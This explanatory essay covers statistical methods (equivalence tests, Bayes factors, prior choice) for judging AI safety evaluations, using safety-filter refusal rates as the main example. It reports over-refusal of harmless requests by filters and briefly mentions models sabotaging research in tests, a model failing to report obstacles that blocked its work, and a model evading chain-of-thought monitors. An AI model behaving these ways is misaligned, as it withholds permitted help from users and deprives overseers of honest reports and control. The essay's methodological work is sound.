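Models sabotage research so rarely in tests that a few hundred runs show little about whether the rate changed. Refusals of harmless requests, the most familiar side effect of a safety filter, are common enough to measure. A filter that blocks dangerous requests will usually block some harmless ones too, and its developer would like to say that users won't notice.

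Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of filters that check users' prompts and the model's responses for information about chemical weapons. With the filters on, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic called the increase slight and said that it "was not statistically significant".

About a year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* listed the same rise in refusals among the first system's tradeoffs because it made the model more frustrating to use. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the refusals and the extra computing "limited the deployment viability" of that system.

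These statements are compatible, since a test can easily miss a real side effect. But anyone in 2025 who took "not statistically significant" to mean "no side effect" drew the wrong conclusion.

### Nineteen extra refusals

A rise of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is 19 extra refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the announcement, gives the difference but shows the two refusal rates only as bars in a chart. For illustration, suppose the model refused 100 of the 5,000 conversations (2.0%) without the filter and 119 (2.38%) with it.

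If these were two separate samples, a two-proportion test would give p = 0.19. With the normal prior used for the worked example, the Bayes factor would favour no change by 3.2 to 1 at a prior scale of 1, and neither hypothesis at a scale of 0.2. So an analyst could report moderate evidence that the filter had no side effect, or no evidence either way, depending on the prior scale.

The p-value also depends on the assumed starting rate. The same 19 extra refusals would give p = 0.08 if the unfiltered model refused 1% of conversations, and 0.24 if it refused 2.5%.

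All of these calculations probably assume the wrong design. Sharma and colleagues describe one random sample of 5,000 conversations, not one for each system, which suggests that they scored the same conversations with and without the filter. A filter can turn an answer into a refusal, but it can't turn a refusal into an answer. If they ran it on saved responses, the illustrative counts would be:

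| | Refused with filter | Answered with filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused without filter | 100 | 0 |
| Answered without filter | 19 | 4,881 |

McNemar's test uses only the 19 conversations that changed. All 19 changed in the same direction, so p is 2 × (1/2)¹⁹, or about 0.000004.

Even that understates the evidence. A filter that has no effect on refusals adds none, so a single extra refusal disproves the null hypothesis. The Bayes factor against it is then infinite, whatever the prior, and doesn't depend on the 100 refusals the model would have made anyway or on the uncertainty about the starting rate.

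It is then useful to estimate how many refusals the filter adds. With 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 0.24% to 0.59%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,900 extra refusals per million similar conversations. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on the filter's benefits, so a test of "exactly no change" cannot determine it.

This analysis works only if the filter runs on the same saved responses. If the evaluator samples new responses for the filtered run, chance will turn some answers into refusals and some refusals into answers. If 59 answers became refusals and 40 refusals became answers, the net rise in refusals would still be 19, but p would be about 0.07.

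In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues explicitly used saved responses. They took 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and generated one response to each. The model refused in 3.6% of the conversations, and the filter blocked a further 3.4%. The filter nearly doubled the refusal rate for these users, and the 95% interval for the increase is about 2.4 to 4.7 points.

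Anthropic evaluated the next system in a "shadow deployment", running the filter on live traffic without letting it block anything. This also counts the filter's effects directly, although the count includes requests that the model would have refused anyway. The new filter flagged 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the original system.

That figure compares two systems that were measured differently and followed different rules about what to block. The original 0.38 points is extra refusals as a share of conversations, each of which may contain several queries. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older type of filter with newer rules and stricter limits on false alarms, and it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The drop from 0.073% to 0.05% is about a third.

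### Three ways to support "no change"

A developer who wants to show that a side effect is negligible first has to define "negligible". The equivalence margin is the largest change that would still count as no change in practice. The evaluator should set it before seeing the data, because a margin chosen afterwards can be made wide enough for almost any result to look negligible.

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the rate changed by at least a chosen margin, and the evaluator needs enough data to reject that. A small, noisy evaluation will therefore fail to establish equivalence, whereas it would pass easily if the standard were only a non-significant difference.

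The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. With a margin of one percentage point and separate samples of 5,000, they work as follows:

1. The estimated rise is 0.38 points, with a standard error of 0.29. If the true rise were a full point, the estimate would be 2.1 standard errors too low. The p-value is 0.017, so the evaluator can reject a rise that large.
2. If the true change were a fall of one point, the estimate would be 4.7 standard errors too high. The evaluator can reject that as well.
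3. Both p-values are below 0.05, so the evaluator can report that the change is smaller than one point in either direction.

Running two tests doesn't require halving the significance threshold. The true change can't be both a large rise and a large fall, so at most one of the two null hypotheses can be true, and wrongly reporting equivalence would require rejecting that one. As Patra and Jha explain, the procedure amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Here the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.86 points, which is inside a one-point margin but not a half-point margin.

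Bayesian analysts can use the same margin to calculate either the posterior probability that the change lies within it or an interval-null Bayes factor. This Bayes factor is the odds that the change lies within the margin after seeing the data, divided by the odds before.

The table shows the result of each method for separate samples with 100 and 119 refusals. At the assumed average refusal rate of about 2.2%, a difference of half a percentage point corresponds to a log odds ratio of ±0.23, and a difference of one point to ±0.48. The posterior probabilities use only the normal prior, with no extra weight on a difference of exactly zero.

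| Method | Margin of 0.5 points | Margin of 1 point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalence test | p = 0.34, not shown | p = 0.017, shown |
| Point-null BF01, scale 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Point-null BF01, scale 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Probability within the margin, scale 1 | 67% | 98.6% |
| Probability within the margin, scale 0.2 | 84% | 99.9% |
| Interval-null Bayes factor for "within", scale 1 | 8.9 | 127 |
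| Interval-null Bayes factor for "within", scale 0.2 | 1.7 | 20 |

The equivalence test and the posterior probability largely agree. Under a very wide prior, the probability that the change is within half a point is 66%, which is almost exactly one minus the p-value of 0.34. An evaluator who required a 95% probability would accept that the change is within the wider margin but not within the narrower one, which matches the result of the equivalence test.

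The paired data allow a more precise answer. If the filter added refusals to 0.5% of conversations, the evaluator would expect 25 in the sample and would see 19 or fewer about 13% of the time. The increase is probably below half a percentage point, but the data don't rule out an increase that large. If the filter added refusals to 1% of conversations, the evaluator would expect 50, and the chance of seeing 19 or fewer would be less than one in a million.

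Pairing also greatly reduces the number of conversations needed to test the narrower margin. If the true increase were 0.38 points, an evaluator using separate samples would need about 184,000 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of showing that the increase was below half a point. With saved responses, about 20,000 conversations would be enough.

### Why a point-null Bayes factor doesn't show equivalence

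The point-null Bayes factor is the same in both columns of the table because it doesn't use the margin. It compares an effect of exactly zero with a range of possible effects, and it can favour zero even when a harmful effect is quite likely.

Suppose an evaluator tests a filter on harmless requests that sound dangerous, and refusals rise from 500 in one sample of 5,000 to 530 in another. With a prior scale of 1, the Bayes factor favours no change by 9.4 to 1, just short of the usual threshold for "strong" evidence. But the estimated rise is 0.6 percentage points, which exceeds a margin of half a point. If the filter had any effect, there is a 56% chance that it raised refusals by more than that margin.

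This 56% leaves out the probability that the filter had no effect. If the evaluator had given an effect of exactly zero a 50% probability before the test, the probability of a rise above half a point would be only about 5%. But nearly all of that reassurance comes from the probability given to exactly zero, and a filter that blocks even one harmless request doesn't have an effect of exactly zero.

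A finding of equivalence doesn't show that the effect is zero. Patra and Jha illustrate this with a larger version of their reading-app trial, with 10,000 pupils in each group. The app raises scores by 0.03 standard deviations, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.034). But the 90% interval runs from 0.007 to 0.053, well inside the school district's margin of 0.2. The app probably raises scores, but not by enough to be worth buying. A safety report could likewise describe a side effect as real but too small to matter.

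### How a wide prior helps the developer

A very wide prior favours a developer's claim that nothing else changed, although it works against a claim that a bad behaviour became rarer. For 100 and 119 refusals, the point-null Bayes factor in favour of no change rises from 1.0 at a prior scale of 0.2 to 3.2 at a scale of 1 and 16 at a scale of 5. The widest of these priors allows for implausibly large side effects, so an analyst who uses it will find strong evidence that the filter had none.

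Replacing the point null with an interval doesn't solve this problem. With a margin of half a point, the interval-null Bayes factor rises from 1.7 to 8.9 to 50 over the same three scales, while the posterior probability of being within the margin falls from 84% to 67% to 66%. The Bayes factor is so large at a scale of 5 because the prior gave the margin a probability of less than 4%, so a posterior probability of 66% is a large increase.

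The paired data give a more extreme case under a uniform prior, which treats every added refusal rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. They raise the probability that the rate is below 0.5% from 0.5% to 87%. The interval-null Bayes factor is about 1,300, yet there is still a 13% chance that the rate exceeds the 0.5% margin.

The posterior probability has the opposite weakness, because a narrow prior inflates it. At a scale of 0.2, the prior gives a 76% probability that the change is within half a point before anyone looks at a conversation. The data raise this only to 84%, a Bayes factor of just 1.7. A reader who saw "84% likely to be negligible" would naturally assume that most of that confidence came from the test.

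The confidence interval and the margin are the most useful results to report for a claim of no side effect. The posterior probability is a good addition if the developer also reports the prior probability. Either kind of Bayes factor is easy to misread on its own, and the point-null kind tests whether the effect is exactly zero, which is a question few users of the model would ask.

### Setting the margin

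When Sharma and colleagues tuned their filter, they allowed it to add at most 0.5 percentage points of false refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations. They used this limit to set the filter's thresholds, but it would also have been a sensible margin for testing a claim about ordinary traffic. However, the sample of 5,000 was too small to test a margin that strict, even with a paired analysis.

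A margin in percentage points can allow a large relative change. If a model refused 2% of conversations before the intervention, a margin of one point allows 50% more refusals. For a dangerous behaviour that occurred in 0.1% of responses, the same margin allows a rise to 1.1%, eleven times the original rate. Margins for rare behaviours therefore need to limit the ratio between the rates as well as the difference, although very low counts make ratios hard to estimate.

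An average can hide a large effect on a few users. The filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points overall but by 3.4 points in chemistry conversations, where it would fail a one-point margin. It also made more errors on harder questions, wrongly blocking 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder science benchmark. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors, so the problem may shrink. Even so, a developer should set separate margins for the groups most likely to be wrongly blocked.

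A developer who wants to claim that none of 40 behaviours changed by more than its margin does not need a Bonferroni correction if the claim requires all 40 equivalence tests to succeed. If the claim is false, at least one behaviour changed by more than its margin, and that behaviour's test would wrongly succeed at most 5% of the time.

The claim is very hard to establish when all 40 tests must succeed. Even if nothing changed and each test independently had a 90% chance of succeeding, all 40 would succeed only about 1.5% of the time. For an 80% chance that all 40 succeed, each test would need a success rate of about 99.4%, which takes a lot more data. An honest developer will usually have to say that most behaviours stayed within their margins and name the ones for which the data are inconclusive.

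### "About the same" on most tests

In November 2026, OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. This is a claim of equivalence, so its strength depends on how many cases each test had and how large a difference OpenAI would have counted as a change.

Identical scores don't establish that two models are equivalent if the sample is too small. If each model misbehaved in 10 of 200 independent cases, the 90% interval for the difference would run from −3.6 to 3.6 percentage points. If each misbehaved in 1,000 of 20,000, the interval would run from −0.36 to 0.36 points. Only the second result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of one point.

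The word "most" also needs numbers to support it. OpenAI said that in two tests the new model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. We should expect two false alarms from 40 tests, and about one of them would look like a worsening. The two results OpenAI reported could therefore be noise, or they could be real side effects that were large enough to detect, while smaller ones went unnoticed in the other tests. Reporting an interval for each test, rather than an average over all of them, would help readers judge.

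Even if every equivalence test succeeds, the tests cover only the behaviours they measure. GPT-6 Astra broke safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but separate tests by OpenAI suggested that the newer model could evade monitors that read its written reasoning, at least when told to. A comparison limited to rule-breaking would not have shown this.

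## Who should choose the prior, and what a report should state

A wide prior helps a developer claim that nothing else changed, while a prior centred near the observed result helps them claim that a behaviour became rarer. A developer who picks the prior after seeing the counts can therefore use equally strong data to support either claim.

In the worked example, the developer wants the behaviour to fall. After seeing the 32 and 17 cases, they could claim that such training should roughly halve the odds, and use a normal prior centred on a halving with a scale of 0.1. The Bayes factor for a change would then be 9.8, just short of "strong" evidence.

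Suppose the counts were reversed, with 17 cases before training and 32 after, and the behaviour was a side effect. With independent uniform priors on the two rates, the data favour no change by 2.6 to 1. If the developer instead defines "a change" as a roughly tenfold rise, the data favour no change by 72 to 1. The p-value is about 0.03 whichever way round the counts are, and all these Bayes factors are correctly calculated.

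Developers can manipulate both p-values and Bayes factors by choosing which behaviours to report or when to stop collecting responses. With Bayes factors, they can also manipulate the result by choosing the prior.

The simplest protection is for the developer to register its priors for both the target behaviour and side effects with an outsider before sampling any responses. Anyone who uses a narrow prior for the benefits and a very wide one for the side effects should have to explain why. Using an e-value with the registered prior would also cap the false-alarm rate, even if the prior was bad.

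### Where the prior could come from

A software default costs nothing, lets readers compare results from different developers, and leaves nobody free to tune the prior. The trouble is that there are several defaults. For the worked example, the default log-odds test favours a change by 2.4 to 1, while the default independent test favours no change by 2.6 to 1. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, use a third method for tables of counts, a common shortcut that needs only the chi-squared statistic and the sample size. For a two-by-two table it is

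BF10 ≈ exp[(χ² − ln n)/2]

With χ² = 4.83 and n = 1,000, this favours no change by 2.8 to 1, about the same as a zero-centred normal prior with a scale of 9. There is more than one default prior, so a regulator who wanted everyone to use "the default" would have to specify which one.

Another option is to base the prior on the measured effects of earlier interventions. In *Multiple Perspectives on Inference for Two Simple Statistical Scenarios* (van Dongen, van Doorn and colleagues, 2019), Andrew Gelman took this approach to judge whether an allergy drug was associated with birth defects. He considered all the drugs that pregnant women take and guessed that most of their associations with birth defects would be within one percentage point of zero. If so, the data at hand added little.

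Past interventions are in principle the most defensible source for the prior, because they replace a guess with a record, but that record has to include unpublished interventions. Suppose a developer's published interventions typically cut the odds by 55%, and the true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log odds. A normal prior with that centre and standard deviation gives a Bayes factor of 7.1 for the worked example. If including the unpublished interventions reduced the typical cut to 10%, with the same standard deviation, the Bayes factor would be 3.2.

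The analyst also has to remove sampling error from the spread of the measured effects. If the measured effects have a standard deviation of 0.42 and each has a standard error of 0.3, the true effects have a standard deviation of only about 0.3 (the square root of 0.42² − 0.3²). The record may also be short, or out of date if a new training method on a new model has little in common with the last ten.

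Experts could supply the prior instead, or an outside evaluator could fix one before testing, and either could use knowledge that no default prior contains. They can check a proposed prior by converting it into predicted counts, a step that Schad and colleagues include in their workflow as a prior predictive check. If the old version's rate is 6.4%, a zero-centred prior with a scale of 1 implies that the new version will probably show the behaviour in between 5 and 163 of 500 responses, ignoring sampling error. It also implies that a rise is as likely as a fall. An expert who finds these predictions absurd can identify a problem with the prior before any data could influence their judgement.

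In the discussion that van Dongen and colleagues organised, the statistician Christian Hennig doubted that analysts could smoothly translate knowledge of the subject into a prior. Gelman found it hard to imagine answering the questions without such knowledge. Both points seem right, and together they suggest asking experts for rough ranges and not trusting the third digit of the resulting Bayes factor. An outside evaluator may know less than the developer about what the training was likely to do, or may have a reputation for scepticism to protect. The developer and the evaluator could therefore each submit a prior, and the report could give both results. In the worked example, a developer who forecast roughly a halving would get a Bayes factor of 6.8, and an evaluator using the default scale of 1 would get 2.5.

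The last option is to plot the Bayes factor as a curve over many priors. This removes the temptation to tune the prior, and it reflects how vague most people's expectations are. But someone still has to decide what to do about the intervention, and a reader with no view on plausible effect sizes can't use the curve to decide. A sensible compromise is to commit to one prior in advance, publish the whole curve as well, and mark the range of priors the evaluator considered plausible before testing.

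### Sensitivity curves

A sensitivity curve plots the Bayes factor against the prior scale. For the worked example with a zero-centred normal prior, the curve starts at 1 when the scale is zero, rises to a peak of 2.9 at a scale of about 0.6, then declines slowly, falling below 1 at about 3.1. It stays above 2 for scales between about 0.25 and 1.4.

The curve's most useful feature is its low peak, which shows that no prior of this kind makes the evidence for a change even "moderate", so arguing about the exact scale is pointless. The long, gentle decline shows that only an extreme prior would reverse the result. If the alternative hypothesis allows only decreases, the curve peaks at 5.7 and stays above 3 for scales between about 0.2 and 1.9. The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided alternative matters more here than any reasonable change of scale, so the evaluator should report which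 one they chose.

Schad and colleagues warn that Bayes factors can also vary considerably between replications of the same experiment. If the true rates were 6.4% and 3.4%, and many evaluators each repeated the worked example with a prior scale of 1, about four in five of their Bayes factors would fall between roughly 0.4 and 40. Sampling error would change the result much more than any sensible change of prior, but a sensitivity curve does not show this because it holds the counts fixed.

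Software also usually has to estimate Bayes factors for complex models by random sampling. Schad and colleagues note that with too few samples, the estimate may change from one run to the next. It may also be stable but wrong. They test for this by simulating data from known hypotheses and checking whether the method recovers the right probabilities. A regression with many behaviours and prompts needs such checks, though a comparison of two proportions hardly does.

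### Bayes factor functions

A Bayes factor function is a sensitivity curve with a horizontal axis that is easier to interpret. *On Bayes factor functions* (Datta, Guha and colleagues, 2025) defines it as assigning a Bayes factor to each setting of the prior, and recommends labelling each setting with the effect size at which the prior peaks. A reader can then look up "a halving" instead of "a scale of 0.7".

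That requires priors that peak away from zero. One choice is the normal-moment prior, which is a normal density multiplied by the square of the effect. It has two equal peaks, one for a rise and one for a fall, and its density at exactly zero is zero. Datta, Shudde and Johnson (2023), in *Bayes Factors Based on Test Statistics and Non-Local Moment Prior Densities*, give formulas that need only an ordinary test statistic. For a two-sided z-test, the simplest version reduces to

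BF10 = (1 + k)^(−3/2) × [1 + kz²/(1 + k)] × exp[(z²/2) × k/(1 + k)]

where k is now half the square of the hypothesised effect measured in standard errors. For the worked example it gives these values:

| Hypothesised fall in the odds (or the equivalent rise) | BF10 |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 25% | 2.9 |
| 40% | 3.9 |
| 50% | 3.5 |
| 75% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0.34 |

The data favour no change over any hypothesised effect larger than about 4.4-fold. They most favour a fall of around 40%, but even for that effect the evidence is only just moderate. Readers can understand this table without knowing anything about prior scales.

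The 2023 paper argues that Bayes factor functions remove much of the subjectivity of choosing a single alternative. They do so for the effect size, but the analyst still chooses the shape of the prior. In the earlier example, a model refused 250 of 5,000 harmless requests both before and after a filter. The default normal prior gives a Bayes factor of 10.9 in favour of no change, while a normal-moment prior that peaks at a halving and a doubling gives 160 for the same data.

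The second prior gives very little weight to small changes, so identical counts are strong evidence against an alternative hypothesis that uses it. Datta and colleagues present this as an advantage in the 2025 paper. They prove that with a related family of priors, evidence for a true null hypothesis grows exponentially with the square root of the sample size, rather than only in proportion to that square root, as it does with ordinary priors. The advantage is doubtful for a safety claim, because a developer could report a Bayes factor of 160 to 1 in favour of a filter having no side effect, using an alternative hypothesis that gives little weight to the small side effects a filter is most likely to have.

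### Working backwards from the conclusion

In a reverse-Bayes analysis, the analyst starts with a conclusion and works out what prior would produce it. The reader then judges whether anyone could reasonably hold that prior, which is often easier than choosing one.

In the worked example, a normal prior centred on zero would need a scale of about 9.5 to give even moderate evidence that nothing changed. That prior allows the odds to change by a factor of more than a hundred million, so a reader can dismiss the conclusion. To get moderate evidence for a change, the analyst must rule out rises in advance, centre the prior on a fall, or use a prior that gives little weight to small changes.

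The same method works for the prior probability. With the zero-centred normal prior most favourable to an effect, a reader would have to start about 87% sure that the training had an effect to end up 95% sure.

The same approach also works for estimates. If an analyst leaves out the null hypothesis and uses a zero-centred prior with a scale below 0.66, the 95% posterior interval for the log odds ratio includes zero. A scale of 0.66 puts 95% of the prior on changes in the odds of no more than about 3.6-fold, which is a reasonable expectation for safety training. So a moderately sceptical reader could reasonably remain unconvinced by p = 0.03, but no reasonable prior of this kind would support the claim that the data show no change.

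### Two trials where p-values and Bayes factors disagree

In *When Evidence and Significance Collide*, Bartoš, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2022) applied these tools to two medical trials. The first screened older people for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Screening reduced the rate of harmful events by 4%, with p = 0.045, and the investigators reported a small net benefit. The second tested an early invasive treatment for cardiac arrest. The treatment raised the odds of surviving with good brain function by 63%, but p was 0.09, and the investigators reported no significant improvement.

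| | Screening trial | Cardiac arrest trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p-value | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| Highest BF10 under any prior they tried | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| BF10 with a default prior | 0.15 | 1.1 |

Under the default prior, the data favour no benefit from screening by 6.7 to 1. The investigators planned the trial assuming a 30% reduction, and the data favour no effect over a reduction of exactly 30% by more than 1,000 to 1. In the cardiac arrest trial, by contrast, the data give weak to moderate evidence of a benefit under a broad range of priors.

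The comparison is a good warning against treating p = 0.045 as a success and p = 0.09 as a failure. The 1,000 to 1 figure shows that the planners were far too optimistic about screening, but a 4% reduction could be real and worth having. The planning assumption is still valuable because the investigators wrote it down before they had any results. Safety evaluators who calculate a sample size also have to state the effect they hope to detect, so readers can check whether a later prior is consistent with it.

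### Rival analysts, the same data

Van Dongen and colleagues tested whether the choice of method changes what careful statisticians conclude. They gave two published data sets to four teams with different allegiances and asked each for an analysis and interpretation of about 300 words. The teams then argued by email.

The first data set resembles a before-and-after safety test. Birth defects occurred in 97 of 1,685 pregnancies without the allergy drug cetirizine and in 14 of 181 with it.

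- Daniël Lakens and Christian Hennig found p = 0.37. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of ten percentage points, but they thought that even five points would probably be unacceptable, and their interval included five.
- Richard Morey and S. Homer estimated a 37% rise in the odds and could not rule out a rise of 124%.
- Quentin Gronau, Johnny van Doorn and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers got a Bayes factor of 1.6 for no association with a two-sided prior of scale 1, and 1.8 for a harmful association with a one-sided prior of scale 0.4. They varied the one-sided scale from 0.01 to 2, and the Bayes factor for harm never exceeded 1.84.
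- Gelman found a difference of two percentage points with a standard error of two, and wanted a prior based on similar drugs.

All four teams judged the data inconclusive. They also judged the second data set inconclusive. It showed a correlation between stress and brain activity in 13 patients, with a p-value of 0.047 and a two-sided Bayes factor of 2.

When the prior changed, the Bayes factor for cetirizine went from favouring one hypothesis to favouring the other, but this misled nobody because the team described both values as almost no evidence.

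This is encouraging, but the study was small, with eight expert analysts, and the organisers deliberately avoided data with an obvious answer. Hennig wondered whether the teams would have disagreed more if the data had made it harder to avoid a firm conclusion. Morey pointed out that "none of us had anything invested in these questions", whereas people who publish an analysis usually do. A developer about to release a model also has a stake in the result. The study suggests that disinterested experts can use any of these methods safely, but it provides little evidence about analysts who want a particular answer.

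### How AI papers report their priors

A limited search of research papers found no safety evaluation that reports a Bayes factor, though developers' system cards may contain some. Safety studies more often report p-values and confidence intervals. For example, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) uses McNemar p-values and Wilson intervals to compare harm rates in English and other languages.

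The closest example is McMillan (2026), *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, which tested whether coding agents follow written instructions. McMillan ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and checked whether it began each new function with a required comment. Neither the length of the instruction file nor a contradictory instruction in a second file had a detectable effect. The Bayes factors favoured no effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for the contradiction.

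McMillan used the software's default normal priors, whose width depends on how much each variable varies in the data, and gives their approximate scales as 1 and 2. The paper also describes repeating the analysis with scales from 0.5 to 5. This is better reporting than most, but a scale of 2 allows for fiftyfold changes in the odds, which makes "no effect" look better. Under the normal-prior formula, a Bayes factor of 19 to 1 at a scale of 2 would become about 5 to 1 at 0.5 and 47 to 1 at 5. All three favour no effect, but the abstract gives the Bayes factors without the prior, so someone who reads only the abstract can't tell how much of the 19 is due to the prior's width.

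Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, studied people instead of models. They analysed 815 responses to measure how 13 opinions changed after people read texts about AI, most of which had versions with and without human-like descriptions of the technology. Their prior was normal and centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one-eighth of the width of each answer scale, or half a point on a five-point question. Tying the prior to the answer scale makes it easy to understand, but they chose the figure partly from the effects they had observed for each text separately, so the data helped to set the prior.

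Hou and colleagues also repeated the analysis with the prior half as wide and one and a half times as wide, and published every result. For the texts about language models, the number of opinions with at least moderate evidence of no effect was 2 with the narrow prior, 7 with the chosen one and 10 with the wide one. The finding that "seven out of thirteen outcomes favored the null" therefore depends heavily on the prior, which readers can see only from the full table. Hou and colleagues describe the results as generally consistent, which is fair in the sense that no opinion had good evidence for an effect under one prior and good evidence against it under another.

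Priors matter less when a study uses Bayes factors only to rank things. Liu and colleagues built a score from Bayes factors to measure how well 40 configurations of AI agents reproduced the results of human experiments. Changing the scale of their main prior from 0.5 to 1.0 gave almost the same ranking (rank correlation of at least 0.998). A wider prior shifts all the scores in a similar way, so it can move one Bayes factor across a threshold without changing the ranking much.

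### A model paragraph

A reader should be able to recalculate every figure in a report and see who made each choice, and when. For the worked example, this takes one long paragraph:

> An outside evaluator tested the model before and after a single training run. For each version, the evaluator drew a separate random sample of 500 prompts and generated one response to each. The same judge labelled all the responses without knowing which version produced them. The behaviour appeared in 32 responses before training (6.4%) and 17 after it (3.4%), a fall of 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.7). The odds ratio was 0.51 (0.28 to 0.94), and a two-sided two-proportion test gave p = 0.028. Before testing, the evaluator chose a normal prior on the log odds ratio, centred on zero with a scale of 1, which puts 95% of its weight on odds ratios between 0.14 and 7.1. With this prior,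 the Bayes factor for a change is 2.5. It stays between 1.5 and 2.9 for scales from 0.2 to 2, and favours no change only at scales above 3.1. With independent uniform priors on the two rates, the Bayes factor for no change would be 2.6, but the evaluator rejected those priors in advance because they predict an average behaviour rate of 50%. The evaluator fixed the sample size before testing, analysed the results once and tested no other behaviours. The results are weak evidence that the training changed this model's behaviour rate, and the size of any fall is very uncertain.
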